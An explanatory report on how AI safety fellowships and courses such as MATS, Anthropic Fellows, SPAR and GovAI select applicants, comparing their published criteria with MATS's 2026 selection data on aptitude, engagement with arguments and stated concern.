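# What AI safety fellowships and courses reward in their applicants: ability, engagement with arguments, or stated concern

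## What does an application to an AI safety programme consist of, and what could it reward?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of the work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and some concerns policy and law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy.

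People who run training programmes in this field mostly have the worst of these outcomes in mind, which they usually call "catastrophic risk". There is no agreed threshold for what counts. *California SB 53* (2025), a law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) that gives expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Many people in the field mean something far larger, up to human extinction. An applicant who writes "I am worried about catastrophic risk" could mean either, and the person reading the form could take it to mean either.

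### The programmes

Much of the field's training happens outside university degrees. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Fellows spend about three months on a project supervised by a mentor, a researcher who normally meets them for at least an hour a week. People apply to a stream, which is the line of work of one mentor or a small group of mentors, much as they would apply to a PhD supervisor. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of computing, plus housing and travel. According to MATS's analysis of its own selection (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in eighteen.

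The Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the company that develops the Claude models, lasts four months. Mentors pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full time. The fellowship can therefore also work as a long job trial.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a smaller commitment. It is remote and part-time, usually 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. It listed more than 130 projects for spring 2026 and requires no previous research experience.

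Introductory courses come before any of this. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2022, teaches free online courses in small discussion groups. Its usual starting point, *AGI Strategy*, takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) BlueDot rejects more than half of the applications to this course, according to its *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*.

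The programmes supply one another with applicants. BlueDot Impact's page for a more advanced course, *Technical AI Safety*, presents it as preparation for MATS, Anthropic Fellows and SPAR, and MATS recommends SPAR to people who need research experience. What a course rewards in its applicants therefore has some influence on who has a track record when applying to a fellowship two years later.

### From the form to the mentor's choice

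The winter 2027 MATS application includes nearly every stage an applicant is likely to meet at any programme. On the form, applicants describe their background, name two referees and write two answers of about 200 to 600 words each. Some fields of research have up to three further questions. Applicants also take a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems. Those who advance and want to do empirical work (experiments on AI models) take one or two standardised assessments of technical skill and "research taste", meaning judgement about what is worth investigating and how. The coding test alone takes three to five hours.

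The remaining applicants then choose streams and answer questions specific to each. Around this point MATS contacts some of the referees and, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, sends them its own form instead of asking for a letter. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often hold interviews or set further tasks, and rank the people they would take. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to give each person at most one offer. Applications closed on 6 September, with offers due in early to mid-November.

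Some of these tasks are work tests, in which the applicant does a task resembling the job and someone grades it. MATS used one to assess research taste in its summer 2026 round. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes four tiers of results, from "Exceeds" to "Below expectations", and a separate label, "Cheated", for applicants flagged for misusing AI tools. Written answers produced by a chatbot are also poor evidence about the applicant, so MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of the application unless a form or test expressly allows it.

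Other programmes rearrange or drop stages. Anthropic's listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts put the reference check first, followed by technical assessments and interviews, and then a research discussion. Applicants submit a CV, work samples, references and a reason for their interest in a particular research area, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. SPAR tells prospective mentors that they decide almost everything, including what to ask applicants and whether to take anyone, so the odds vary widely between projects. In autumn 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% found a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. Some of that gap may reflect keener or better applicants, but a good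 part of it surely comes from applying to more projects.

### Three qualities, and three invented answers

A programme could reward at least three things in an application. Aptitude is the ability to do the work, including skill in research, programming, mathematics and writing, and the record that shows it. Engagement with arguments means applicants show that they understand the case for and against AI risk and can reason about it, whatever they conclude. Stated concern means applicants say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that they are motivated by preventing it.

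The question, applicants and answers in this example are invented to show the difference. Suppose a form asks, "Why do you want to work on AI safety, and what would you work on first?"

Ana writes:

> Last spring I reran a published experiment on catching language models that hide errors in their code. Some test examples had leaked into the training data. I rebuilt the dataset, and the detection rate fell from 91% to 64%. The original team has since corrected its results. I would start by checking two similar methods the same way. I enjoy this sort of problem, and your mentors work on good ones.

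Emil writes:

> One argument for worry is that we can only correct behaviour we see, so a system that behaves well only while someone is watching would pass every test. I think the weak step is the assumption that training gives a system lasting aims of its own. If models pursued the same goal across very different tasks, I would take the argument more seriously. For now I think this kind of catastrophe is unlikely. I would first work out what evidence could settle the question. I have never done research, and I can't program.

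Clara writes:

> I believe advanced AI could kill everyone I love, and hardly anyone is trying to stop it. Since I understood this, I have thought about little else. I have given notice at my job. I don't mind what I work on first, as long as it helps prevent this.

Ana's answer is strong on aptitude, Emil's on engagement with arguments and Clara's on stated concern, though Emil's clear writing also shows aptitude. A mentor who needs experiments run by August would take Ana, while someone filling a seat in a discussion group might well prefer Emil.

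Emil's answer shows strong engagement because he identifies the premise on which the argument depends and names evidence that would change his mind. It would be just as strong if equally good reasoning had led him to alarm. A reader of Clara's answer can see her declaration but can't directly see her motives. Ana may be very worried about AI and simply not have mentioned it. Organisers often speak of "mission alignment", which means sharing the programme's aim, usually that of reducing catastrophic risk from AI. The term mixes concern with motivation and career plans, so two reviewers can score different things under the same heading.

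Real application questions seldom separate these qualities. For its Residency, another of its programmes, MATS asks applicants what they would do if they did not get a place. A reviewer could reasonably give a high mark to "The same research, unpaid", which suggests concern, or to "I have offers from two laboratories", which suggests ability.

### What can pass for them

Track record is the most respectable proxy for engagement and concern. A paper on AI safety is direct evidence of skill, but an application reader may also infer that anyone who spent a year on the subject knows the arguments and cares about the outcome. Both inferences can be wrong, since students often write about whatever their supervisor has funding for.

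Contacts are harder to interpret. In the summer 2026 round at MATS, 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were ranked by at least one stream, meaning they were placed on its list of applicants it would take, against 7.2% of everyone else. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* gives these figures and warns that such comparisons are heavily confounded, because people who fell at an early stage often had no referees on file, which lowers the rate for everyone else. The referee may have seen the applicant do excellent work, or the applicant may equally have moved to the right city and met the right people. MATS describes having such a referee as the easiest available sign that a person is already "in the field". That is a fair description, but it leaves open which of the three qualities, if any, the sign tracks.

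Applications can also reward vocabulary. SPAR advises applicants to cite concrete papers or topics rather than say that they follow the discussion. This is sensible because specifics are harder to fake, though still not very hard. If Clara had written that she worries about "deceptive alignment" (a system behaving well only to avoid correction) and hopes to contribute to "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising models more capable than their supervisors), she would seem much closer to Emil's level of understanding without having added any reasoning. Emil uses no jargon, and a reviewer with two hundred forms to read might not notice how much he has understood.

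### How anyone could tell what a programme rewards

A programme's web page states its criteria, but what its scoring rewards depends on the weights in the rubric and on how mentors judge the applications that reach them. Finding this out requires data on rejected applicants as well as admitted ones, because the traits that admitted people share also depend on who applied. If 80% of a cohort can program well and 80% of the applicants could too, selection did not favour programmers. If only 30% of the applicants could, selection favoured programming ability or something correlated with it.

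Organisers analysing such data often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked successful applicant scored higher than a randomly picked unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half. If two successful applicants scored 80 and 60, and three unsuccessful ones scored 70, 50 and 40, the successful applicant is ahead in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 1 means the successful applicant always scored higher, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Among empirical applicants who had reached the mentors' stage at MATS, having a referee at an AI safety organisation predicted being ranked with an AUC of only 0.568, which is much less impressive than 19.6% against 7.2%.

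Rank correlation, often written ρ, compares two orderings of the same people, such as by test score and by a mentor's ranking of their work. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they have no consistent relation and −1 if one reverses the other. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for. If CVs and test scores together predict mentors' ratings of fellows with an R-squared of 0.25, they account for a quarter of the variation in those ratings.

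Range restriction means that the correlation between a score and an outcome is weaker when measured only among people already selected on that score. Here are eight invented applicants in order of their test results, with how their research would have ranked if all eight had been admitted (1 is best).

| Place on the test | Place for research |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 |
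| 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 |

Across all eight applicants, the rank correlation is 0.83, so the test is very good. If the programme admits the top four, the rank correlation among them is exactly 0. The organisers see only these four, so they might conclude that the test is worthless and drop it, even though it kept out the four people who would have done the worst research.

In 2026 MATS gave its empirical applicants a composite score, a weighted sum of ratings that decided whose applications mentors would see. MATS found that the score predicted who got ranked with an AUC of 0.82 in the whole pool and 0.68 among the applicants it had let through. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because applicants who were screened out had little chance of being ranked, so it partly reflects MATS following its own rule. The lower figure is a fairer guide to how far mentors agreed with the score once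 they had seen the applications, though it leaves out the weakest applicants, on whom agreement would probably have been easiest.

Range restriction can also be used to excuse a useless test. A test that measured nothing would also show a correlation near 0 among admitted applicants, so a programme can't use their results alone to distinguish it from a useful test affected by range restriction. To do that, it would have to admit a few people regardless of their scores, or find out what became of those it rejected.

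## What do the programmes say they are looking for?

Most programmes publish a list of what they want in an applicant. These lists are the easiest evidence to get, but organisers write them partly to attract good people and partly to put off unsuitable ones, so a list may include any quality that someone on the team would like to see. Still, the programmes differ in what they ask for, and MATS and Anthropic have both changed their wording over time.

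Most items are easy to sort. "Fluent in Python", for example, is aptitude. The difficult ones are about motive, which people easily confuse with belief. Here the belief is that AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, and the motive is wanting to reduce that chance. Emil, the invented applicant who thinks catastrophe unlikely, could have the motive with very little of the belief. If he put the chance of human extinction at 1%, he might reasonably think that was far too high and spend his career trying to lower it. Someone who put it at zero couldn't honestly claim the motive, so asking for motivation to reduce catastrophic risk excludes complete sceptics but not mild ones.

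### MATS from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 MATS said its ideal applicant would understand alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at the level of someone who had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The applicant would also have technical research experience, ideally at postgraduate level, and strong motivation for a career in alignment, "particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk". These criteria covered engagement, ability and concern, though applicants could meet the first with knowledge of the field alone.

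Critics feared that programmes like MATS would train people who then made AI more powerful. MATS replied, in part, that applying took "earnest engagement with complex AI safety questions" and that its grants, which were well below what a typical fellow could earn as an intern in industry, would put off people who were mainly after money.

The list for the summer 2026 round is very similar. MATS (2026) now expects knowledge equivalent to BlueDot Impact's technical or governance course, and accepts policy research or a suitable policy background in place of technical research. The motivation requirement is now "strong motivation to pursue a career in AI safety research", without mentioning catastrophe. This change may not mean much, since the same announcement describes reducing risks from unaligned AI as one of the world's most urgent problems, and whoever shortened the line may have thought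 the rest was obvious. Taken literally, though, the new wording would suit someone who, like Ana, wants the career because the problems are interesting.

MATS's general guidance, as of October 2026, emphasises motive more. MATS wants people who are "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance", rather than people who want a general career in AI. It explains that its only goal is to reduce catastrophic risk. Applicants should already know the main AI risk models, or accounts of how AI could cause serious harm. The strongest candidates also have good references and either a research record or skills relevant to their stream.

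The same MATS guidance says mentors look for evidence that a person can learn quickly, do strong research and produce meaningful results, all of which are matters of aptitude. Most of the advice on improving one's chances is about aptitude too, such as joining a research programme, taking a master's degree or PhD, practising coding problems and publishing findings. MATS says little about how to show commitment, beyond getting to know people in the field, perhaps because there isn't much honest advice to give.

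### The Anthropic Fellows wording

Anthropic launched its programme in late 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows and published two lists describing what it wanted in applicants. The first, of people who "may be a good fit", began with those "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" and went on to technical background, Python and the ability to carry out research independently. The second gave the selection criteria, under the headings of technical excellence and research potential, and the evidence Anthropic would accept, including competition awards, a degree from a top university programme, open-source projects, coding speed and clear writing. Motivation is not on the second list, and Anthropic did not say what it would accept as evidence of it.

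Motive does come up again in a remark about newcomers. Anthropic said it was just as interested in people new to the field if they had outstanding technical skill and "a genuine commitment to / interest in" making AI safe and beneficial. That wording accepts quite different motives. Clara, who has given notice at her job, meets the condition on motive through commitment, and Ana, who enjoys the problems, meets it through interest.

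For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic divided its criteria into three grades. Candidates "must be" fluent in Python and available full-time for four months. They "may be a good fit" if they want to reduce catastrophic risks, are keen to move into safety research and would be interested in a full-time job at Anthropic. The wish to reduce catastrophic risks is again listed first. Strong candidates "may also have" experience of machine-learning research or of working with large language models. Anthropic was still using this wording in March. If the headings reflect Anthropic's priorities, motive counts for less than fluency in Python and more than experience of working with language models.

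In a blog post for the same cohorts, Anthropic listed "Motivation for the work" after technical fundamentals among the things strong candidates typically have. It described this motivation as excitement about reducing catastrophic risks and a wish to move into empirical safety research.

By May 2026 Anthropic had combined several workstreams into one listing, and the motive it asked for varied between them. For safety and security, it listed motivation to reduce catastrophic risks. The specific criteria for performance (making models faster to train and run) and reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results) did not include this, so only a general wish for safe and beneficial AI applied. This is a little surprising, because both skills are very useful for making AI more capable, and someone who shared the fear of MATS's critics would want to ask about motive there first.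 Perhaps Anthropic expected fewer people with these skills to come from the AI safety community.

For the cohort starting in January 2027, Anthropic still cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials" and doesn't require a PhD, publications or previous work in machine learning. A September careers notice from an engineering school, USC Viterbi (2026), lists strong Python as the main technical requirement, and also lists an interest in Anthropic's mission of reducing potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI. The notice covers five tracks, now including one on economics and policy, and doesn't distinguish between them on motive. The careers office doesn't choose the fellows, but many students will probably conclude from its notice that they need to program well and be interested.

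### Care, commitment and motivation elsewhere

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning engineering for safety work. Its list of what it was looking for in applicants to its October 2026 course began with people "who genuinely care about AI safety" and about AI development going well. Python and some mathematics came next, then a solid understanding of how the applicant might contribute to technical AI safety and how the course would help. However, ARENA required only the technical skills, which it tested in a separate coding assessment. Applicants can show that they care about AI safety only on the form or in an interview about their background and interests.

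ERA, a ten-week research fellowship in Cambridge, makes one of the plainest requests for concern of any programme. In *About the Fellowship*, the organisers call it a "talent-first programme" and welcome people from many subjects "who are committed to our mission". ERA's call for the 2025 fellowship stated that mission as reducing the probability of catastrophic outcomes caused by AI, and ERA describes its winter 2027 fellowship as focused on mitigating catastrophic AI risk. The first stage of the application is mainly short essay questions, which take about two hours, and only the top 20% or so of candidates get an interview. The essays must therefore matter a great deal, whatever the readers reward in them.

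PIBBSS recruits researchers from other disciplines. Its winter fellowship runs from November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town, with a planned cohort of about 20. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), a site that lists fellowships and grants, the fellowship is for researchers "motivated to contribute to AI safety" who are experts in a field that studies complex or intelligent systems, such as neuroscience, ecology or linguistics. It is mainly for people who have a PhD or are working towards one, though anyone with substantial research experience can apply. Applicants write a total of 600 to 800 words on their research background and motivation. An ecologist could be strongly motivated to contribute because AI raises good modelling problems, without being especially afraid of AI.

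Pivotal, a research fellowship in London, is vaguer still. Its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes the early 2026 round as being for anyone who wanted to dedicate at least nine weeks to intensive research. For a later round, Ogar (2026) reports that an applicant's background "matters less than motivation and ability". Motivation could mean concern about AI or a willingness to work hard. Pivotal uses a form, a short video interview, a mentor-specific task and a personal interview, so different people could easily interpret "motivation" differently.

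### Programmes that list no concern about catastrophe

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) puts people into teams of three or four to write a paper in 13 weeks. It exists to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and all its projects address that risk. Its criteria for winter 2027 are technical ability, research ability and communication skills, and do not include concern about existential risk. Past participants include people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety.

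LASR Labs's criteria for research ability include being able to develop a theory of change, which is an account of how a project would lead to the intended result. An applicant who proposes a better test for deception in AI models, for example, would have to explain who would use the test, what they would do differently if a model failed, and why this would make a disaster less likely. A person can do that well without being worried about such a disaster, so the criterion measures engagement with arguments, although LASR Labs classes it as a research skill.

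In April 2026, OpenAI announced a safety fellowship to run from September 2026 to February 2027. It wanted applicants "interested in safety questions that matter for existing and future systems" and gave priority to research ability, technical judgement and execution (OpenAI, 2026). The research areas include ethics, robustness and privacy as well as severe misuse. Someone who cared only about keeping personal data out of language models would fit this description, but might find it harder to fill in the application for Anthropic's safety workstream honestly.

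SPAR lists no motive either. According to its *Research program for AI risks*, it accepts people with a relevant technical or policy background, from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. For spring 2026 it offered about 45 projects in policy and governance, 11 in biosecurity and seven in the philosophy of AI. Mentors on such varied projects want different things and use their own criteria, so some may well care about motive. For questions about a particular project, SPAR advises applicants to explain why their solution would work, what data they would expect from an experiment, and how the findings would advance AI safety, all of which an applicant with no strong feelings about AI could do.

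GovAI, which researches AI governance and policy, lists four criteria in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*: quality of work, relevant expertise, judgement and team fit. Quality of work means clear, insightful and even-handed research, and judgement means being able to choose between research directions. Motive appears under team fit, as "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance", alongside openness to feedback, intellectual honesty and comfort in expressing uncertainty.

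GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* is for people in communications, operations and other roles outside research. It defines quality differently, as performing at the highest level in one's own area, but uses the same wording on team fit. GovAI describes its purpose as helping decision-makers through the transition to a world with advanced AI, and an applicant could share that purpose while expecting the transition to go quite well. Emil would do well under these headings, though he would need more expertise, and Clara's certainty might count against her.

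### Knowledge of the arguments, and something close to a belief test

Apart from MATS, the clearest request for knowledge comes from the organisers of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, an unpaid part-time programme that ran from January to March 2026. They expected applicants to understand four ideas:

- **Instrumental convergence** is the claim that systems with very different goals would find the same steps useful, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off.
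- **The orthogonality thesis** holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.
- **Inner and outer alignment** separate two problems, whether the goal used in training is the right one and whether the trained system really adopts it.
- **Reward hacking** means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

Applicants didn't need to have taken a course, and the organisers were more flexible with people who had deep knowledge of a particular threat, such as cyberattacks.

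All four ideas belong to the case for worrying about AI. A person can understand them and still reject the conclusion, but engaging with the arguments also means knowing what critics say, and none of these programmes lists that as a criterion. An applicant could therefore satisfy the Sydney organisers, or meet MATS's request for familiarity with risk models, while knowing only one side of the debate. GovAI comes closest to asking for knowledge of both sides, since it wants even-handed research.

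The Sydney organisers also came closest to asking for a belief. They warned that the fellowship might not suit people who "believe predicting future technology is pointless". This belief is about forecasting rather than how dangerous AI is, but if nobody can say anything useful about future technology, nobody can say much about the risk from future AI. A person could reach that position by careful reasoning. The organisers wanted applicants to have "more than just a vague interest", but accepted people who hadn't yet decided between AI safety and another career.

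| Programme | Date or cohort | Skill | Knowledge of the arguments | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2023 | Technical research, ideally postgraduate | Equal to an introductory course | Alignment career, particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | Technical research, or a policy background | Equal to a BlueDot Impact technical or governance course | Strong motivation for a safety career |
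| MATS | October 2026 | Research record or relevant competence | Familiarity with risk models | Genuine commitment to the field |
| Anthropic | 2024 launch | Technical excellence, research potential | None required | Reducing catastrophic risks |
| Anthropic, safety | March 2026 | Python required, strong technical background | None listed | Reducing catastrophic risks |
| ARENA | October 2026 | Python and mathematics | How one could contribute to technical safety | Genuine care about AI safety |
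| ERA | Winter 2027 | Talent over credentials | None listed | Commitment to ERA's mission |
| PIBBSS | Winter 2026–27 | Research experience in a relevant field | None listed | Motivation to contribute to AI safety |
| Pivotal | 2026 | Ability | None listed | Motivation, of an unstated kind |
| GovAI, research | Winter 2027 | Expertise, reasoning, writing, judgement | None listed, but even-handedness | Serious interest in a governance career |
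| LASR Labs | Winter 2027 | Technical, research and communication skills | Theory of change | None listed |
| OpenAI | 2026–27 | Research ability, judgement, execution | None listed | Interest in safety questions |
| SPAR | Spring 2026 | Technical or policy background | Depends on the project | None listed |
| Sydney | Early 2026 | Talent, basics of machine learning | Core safety concepts | Strong motivation |

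None of these programmes says it is looking for applicants who believe catastrophe is likely. Anthropic (for safety and security) and ERA ask for a motive tied to catastrophe, as MATS did in 2023. ARENA, PIBBSS and now MATS ask for a motive tied to AI safety in general, which more applicants could share. GovAI looks for interest in the career, and OpenAI looks for interest in the questions. LASR Labs and SPAR list neither a belief nor a motive.

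### Why a published criterion doesn't reveal its weight

ARENA may reward concern more than LASR Labs does, but the lists can't establish this. None of them gives weights, and the order of the items is a poor guide to their importance, since ARENA puts care for AI safety first but requires only technical skill.

Even published weights could mislead, because a criterion affects the result only if applicants differ on it. Suppose a programme scores concern and skill out of ten and counts them equally. Nearly all applicants express similar levels of concern, so the standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) is only 0.5 for concern, compared with 2 for skill. If the two scores are unrelated, each contributes to the variation in the total in proportion to the square of its standard deviation, which is 0.25 for concern and 4 for skill. Concern then accounts for 0.25 out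 of 4.25, or about 6% of the variation, despite carrying half the marks.

Concern can decide an application even when it earns no marks, because a programme might reject the few applicants who seem indifferent in the interview.

MATS, Anthropic and SPAR also encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion, and MATS adds that several past fellows didn't expect to get in. An outsider therefore can't tell which criteria a reviewer would waive, though Anthropic is unusually clear that it requires Python and full-time availability.

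A criterion can also affect who applies. Someone who finds talk of AI catastrophe silly may read "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks" and decide not to apply. Where organisers advertise also affects who applies. In 2023 MATS relied mainly on word of mouth, AI safety discussion groups, online forums and specialist job boards. Its fellows generally came from AI safety circles and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. MATS had recently tried to reach a wider audience on Twitter, YouTube and TikTok, but hadn't yet seen a large influx from those platforms.

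Personal recommendation still matters. Pivotal offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant, and ERA asks the organisers of relevant communities to share its call for applications. If most applicants arrive through people who already worry about AI, a programme could score applicants only on programming and still admit a cohort that is very worried about AI.

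## How did the MATS fellowship score its 2026 applicants, and who was chosen?

Figures for the summer 2026 round of MATS cover both rejected and accepted applicants, which makes it possible to compare what the process rewarded with what MATS said it wanted. They come from 31 short, unsigned analyses dated 10 May 2026, on a website separate from MATS's own. The analyst had anonymised records from five cohorts and was trying to help MATS design its autumn round, and so presumably worked for the programme. The notes on method also refer to a type of file used to instruct Anthropic's coding assistant, so a language model probably did some of the work. The analyst's comments sometimes disagree with the tables, which are the better guide.

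### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

In earlier rounds, mentors did most of the reviewing. In summer 2026, MATS added a central review before the mentors' review. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes the three stages. In the first, applicants gave their background, experience and motivation and chose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model rejected those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second stage, language models graded the remaining applications against rubrics. MATS used these grades to fill most of the places in the third stage, where applicants chose streams and mentors ranked the applicants.

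The numbers at each point are in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Point reached | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to an interview or work test, or otherwise taken up by a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
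| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. The first stage removed 212 people, and the second removed 1,187. If MATS rejected anyone at the first stage for not caring enough about AI risk, they made up at most a tenth of applicants.

For each application to their stream, mentors could see a language model's recommendation, on a scale from "Strong advance" to "Strong reject". According to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, the recommendation was favourable for 97.7% of the applications that mentors went on to rank, but also for 91% of all applications, so its strength was more informative than whether it was favourable. Mentors ranked 5.9% of the applications marked "Strong advance" and 2.1% of those marked "Lean advance", though part of that difference may come from mentors following the recommendations.

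The analyses give different counts of the people who reached the third stage. The figure of 804 is based on the furthest stage on each person's record, and 638 of those people had chosen the empirical track. Other analyses, such as MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, count everyone with a list of streams they applied to, which gives 1,059 people, including 791 on the empirical track. The usual summary, that about 600 people advanced on their composite scores, is closest to the 638.

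Both empirical counts include 147 ranked applicants, so it seems that no mentor ranked the extra 153 people in the larger count. MATS doesn't explain who they were. Perhaps they chose streams but MATS stopped them before a mentor looked at their applications. Nearly all the results for empirical "finalists" use the 791, so if no mentor saw some of those people's applications, the results still partly reflect the earlier cut.

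A low score wasn't always final either, and MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes several ways round it. MATS advanced 14 people because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them. It advanced another 133 because they were recommended for particular streams, and mentors ranked 22. Another 14 applicants had failed the second stage but had trained with a mentor who runs a separate selection process. Eight of them ended up on a stream's list, a much higher rate than among ordinary finalists. The mentor had probably seen them work, which is better evidence than an application form.

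### The composite score

Most empirical applicants depended on the composite score, which MATS calculated as follows:

Composite = 0.50 × research × relevance + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the chosen streams, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it is distant.

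The actual ratings run from 0 to 4, but this example uses a scale of 0 to 100 to make the arithmetic easier to follow. A hypothetical applicant gets 80 for research, 70 for machine-learning engineering, 80 for software, 60 for mathematics and 70 for soft skills. The technical rating is 35 + 24 + 12 = 71. If the applicant's experience is directly relevant, the composite is 40 for research, 24.85 for technical skills and 10.5 for soft skills, or 75.35 in total. If the experience is distant, the research rating falls from 80 to 48, and the composite falls to 24 + 24.85 + 10.5 = 59.35.

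The 16-point difference is larger than the 15 points a perfect soft-skills rating would add. On MATS's own scale, the two totals are about 3.0 and 2.4, and empirical finalists averaged 2.46. The same person would therefore score well above the average finalist or slightly below, depending on whether their past work was in the right area.

The formula has no term for concern about AI or for understanding the arguments about it. Clara, the invented applicant who has given notice at her job, would get no marks for doing so unless a grader treated it as a soft skill. For the previous cohort, human reviewers had scored "AI safety motivation" alongside research independence, publications and technical execution, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* In 2026 MATS still asked applicants about their motivation but gave it no weight in the composite.

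Concern could still help indirectly, because someone who has worried about AI for three years is more likely to have done a relevant project and so to keep all of their research marks. Someone who did the same project out of curiosity would also keep all of theirs.

### How far mentors agreed with the formula

According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mentors ranked 28.7% of the empirical applicants whose composite scores were in the top fifth and 0.9% of those whose scores were in the bottom fifth. Much of this gap comes from the formula, because almost everyone in the top fifth reached the third stage, but only 16% of the bottom fifth did. Among those who reached it, mentors ranked 97 of 337 from the top fifth and three of 55 from the bottom fifth. So mentors tended to prefer applicants with high composite scores, but didn't rank most of them.

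MATS chose the weights by judgement. Its *Are the composite weights right?* uses the 480 finalists who had a complete set of ratings to calculate which weights would best have predicted mentors' choices.

| Rating | MATS's weight | Weight that best fitted mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software | 10.5% | 15% |
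| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

Mentors may still have valued engineers despite the zero. Ratings for engineering, software and mathematics probably overlap a good deal, and when ratings overlap, a model like this can assign the weight to any of them. The new weights also raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, and that was on the same people the analyst had used to find them. Giving all five ratings equal weight did as well as MATS's formula, so the choice of qualities to rate probably mattered more than the exact weights.

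Those 480 finalists weren't typical, either. Mentors ranked 14% of them (65), compared with 26% (82) of the 311 finalists whose ratings were incomplete. The five ratings can't have captured everything that impressed mentors about the second group.

The analyst nonetheless suggested a stricter rule of rejecting all finalists below roughly the 30th or 40th percentile, arguing that mentors almost never rank them. But MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the second, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. A cut at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in that sample, and all 32 received an offer or a place on the waiting list.

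MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* shows that mentors in different fields also valued different skills. In interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, high ratings for mathematics and research were the best predictors of being ranked. In control and oversight, which deals with supervising models that may not be trustworthy, the best predictors were ratings for software and soft skills. In streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, applicants with higher soft-skill ratings were slightly less likely to be ranked, though this may well be statistical noise.

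Individual streams varied even more. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the rank correlation between the composite and a stream's own order of preference ranges from −0.60 to 0.88 across 25 streams. Many streams ranked only five or six applicants, so the extremes could easily be due to chance. Still, an applicant like Ana, with one strong experiment, might reasonably expect some mentors to rate her higher than others would.

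### The risk-ranking score

One number MATS collected comes closer to measuring concern. Applicants ranked a list of AI risks, and MATS scored from 0 to 100 how closely their ranking matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* treats this score as one sign of whether people are working on AI safety "for the right reasons", along with their past activities and how long they have been involved.

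Applicants who ranked risks in an order closer to MATS's did better. The next table divides applicants into fifths by each score and gives the share of each fifth that mentors ranked. The composite column covers only empirical applicants, and the other column covers everyone with a risk-ranking score.

| Fifth | By composite score | By risk-ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Second | 2.7% | 5.3% |
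| Third | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 8.4% | 10.5% |
| Highest | 28.7% | 15.1% |

An applicant in the highest fifth for risk ranking was about four times as likely to be on a stream's list as one in the lowest. The gap between high and low scorers was much larger for the composite, but MATS also used the composite to decide which applicants reached the mentors.

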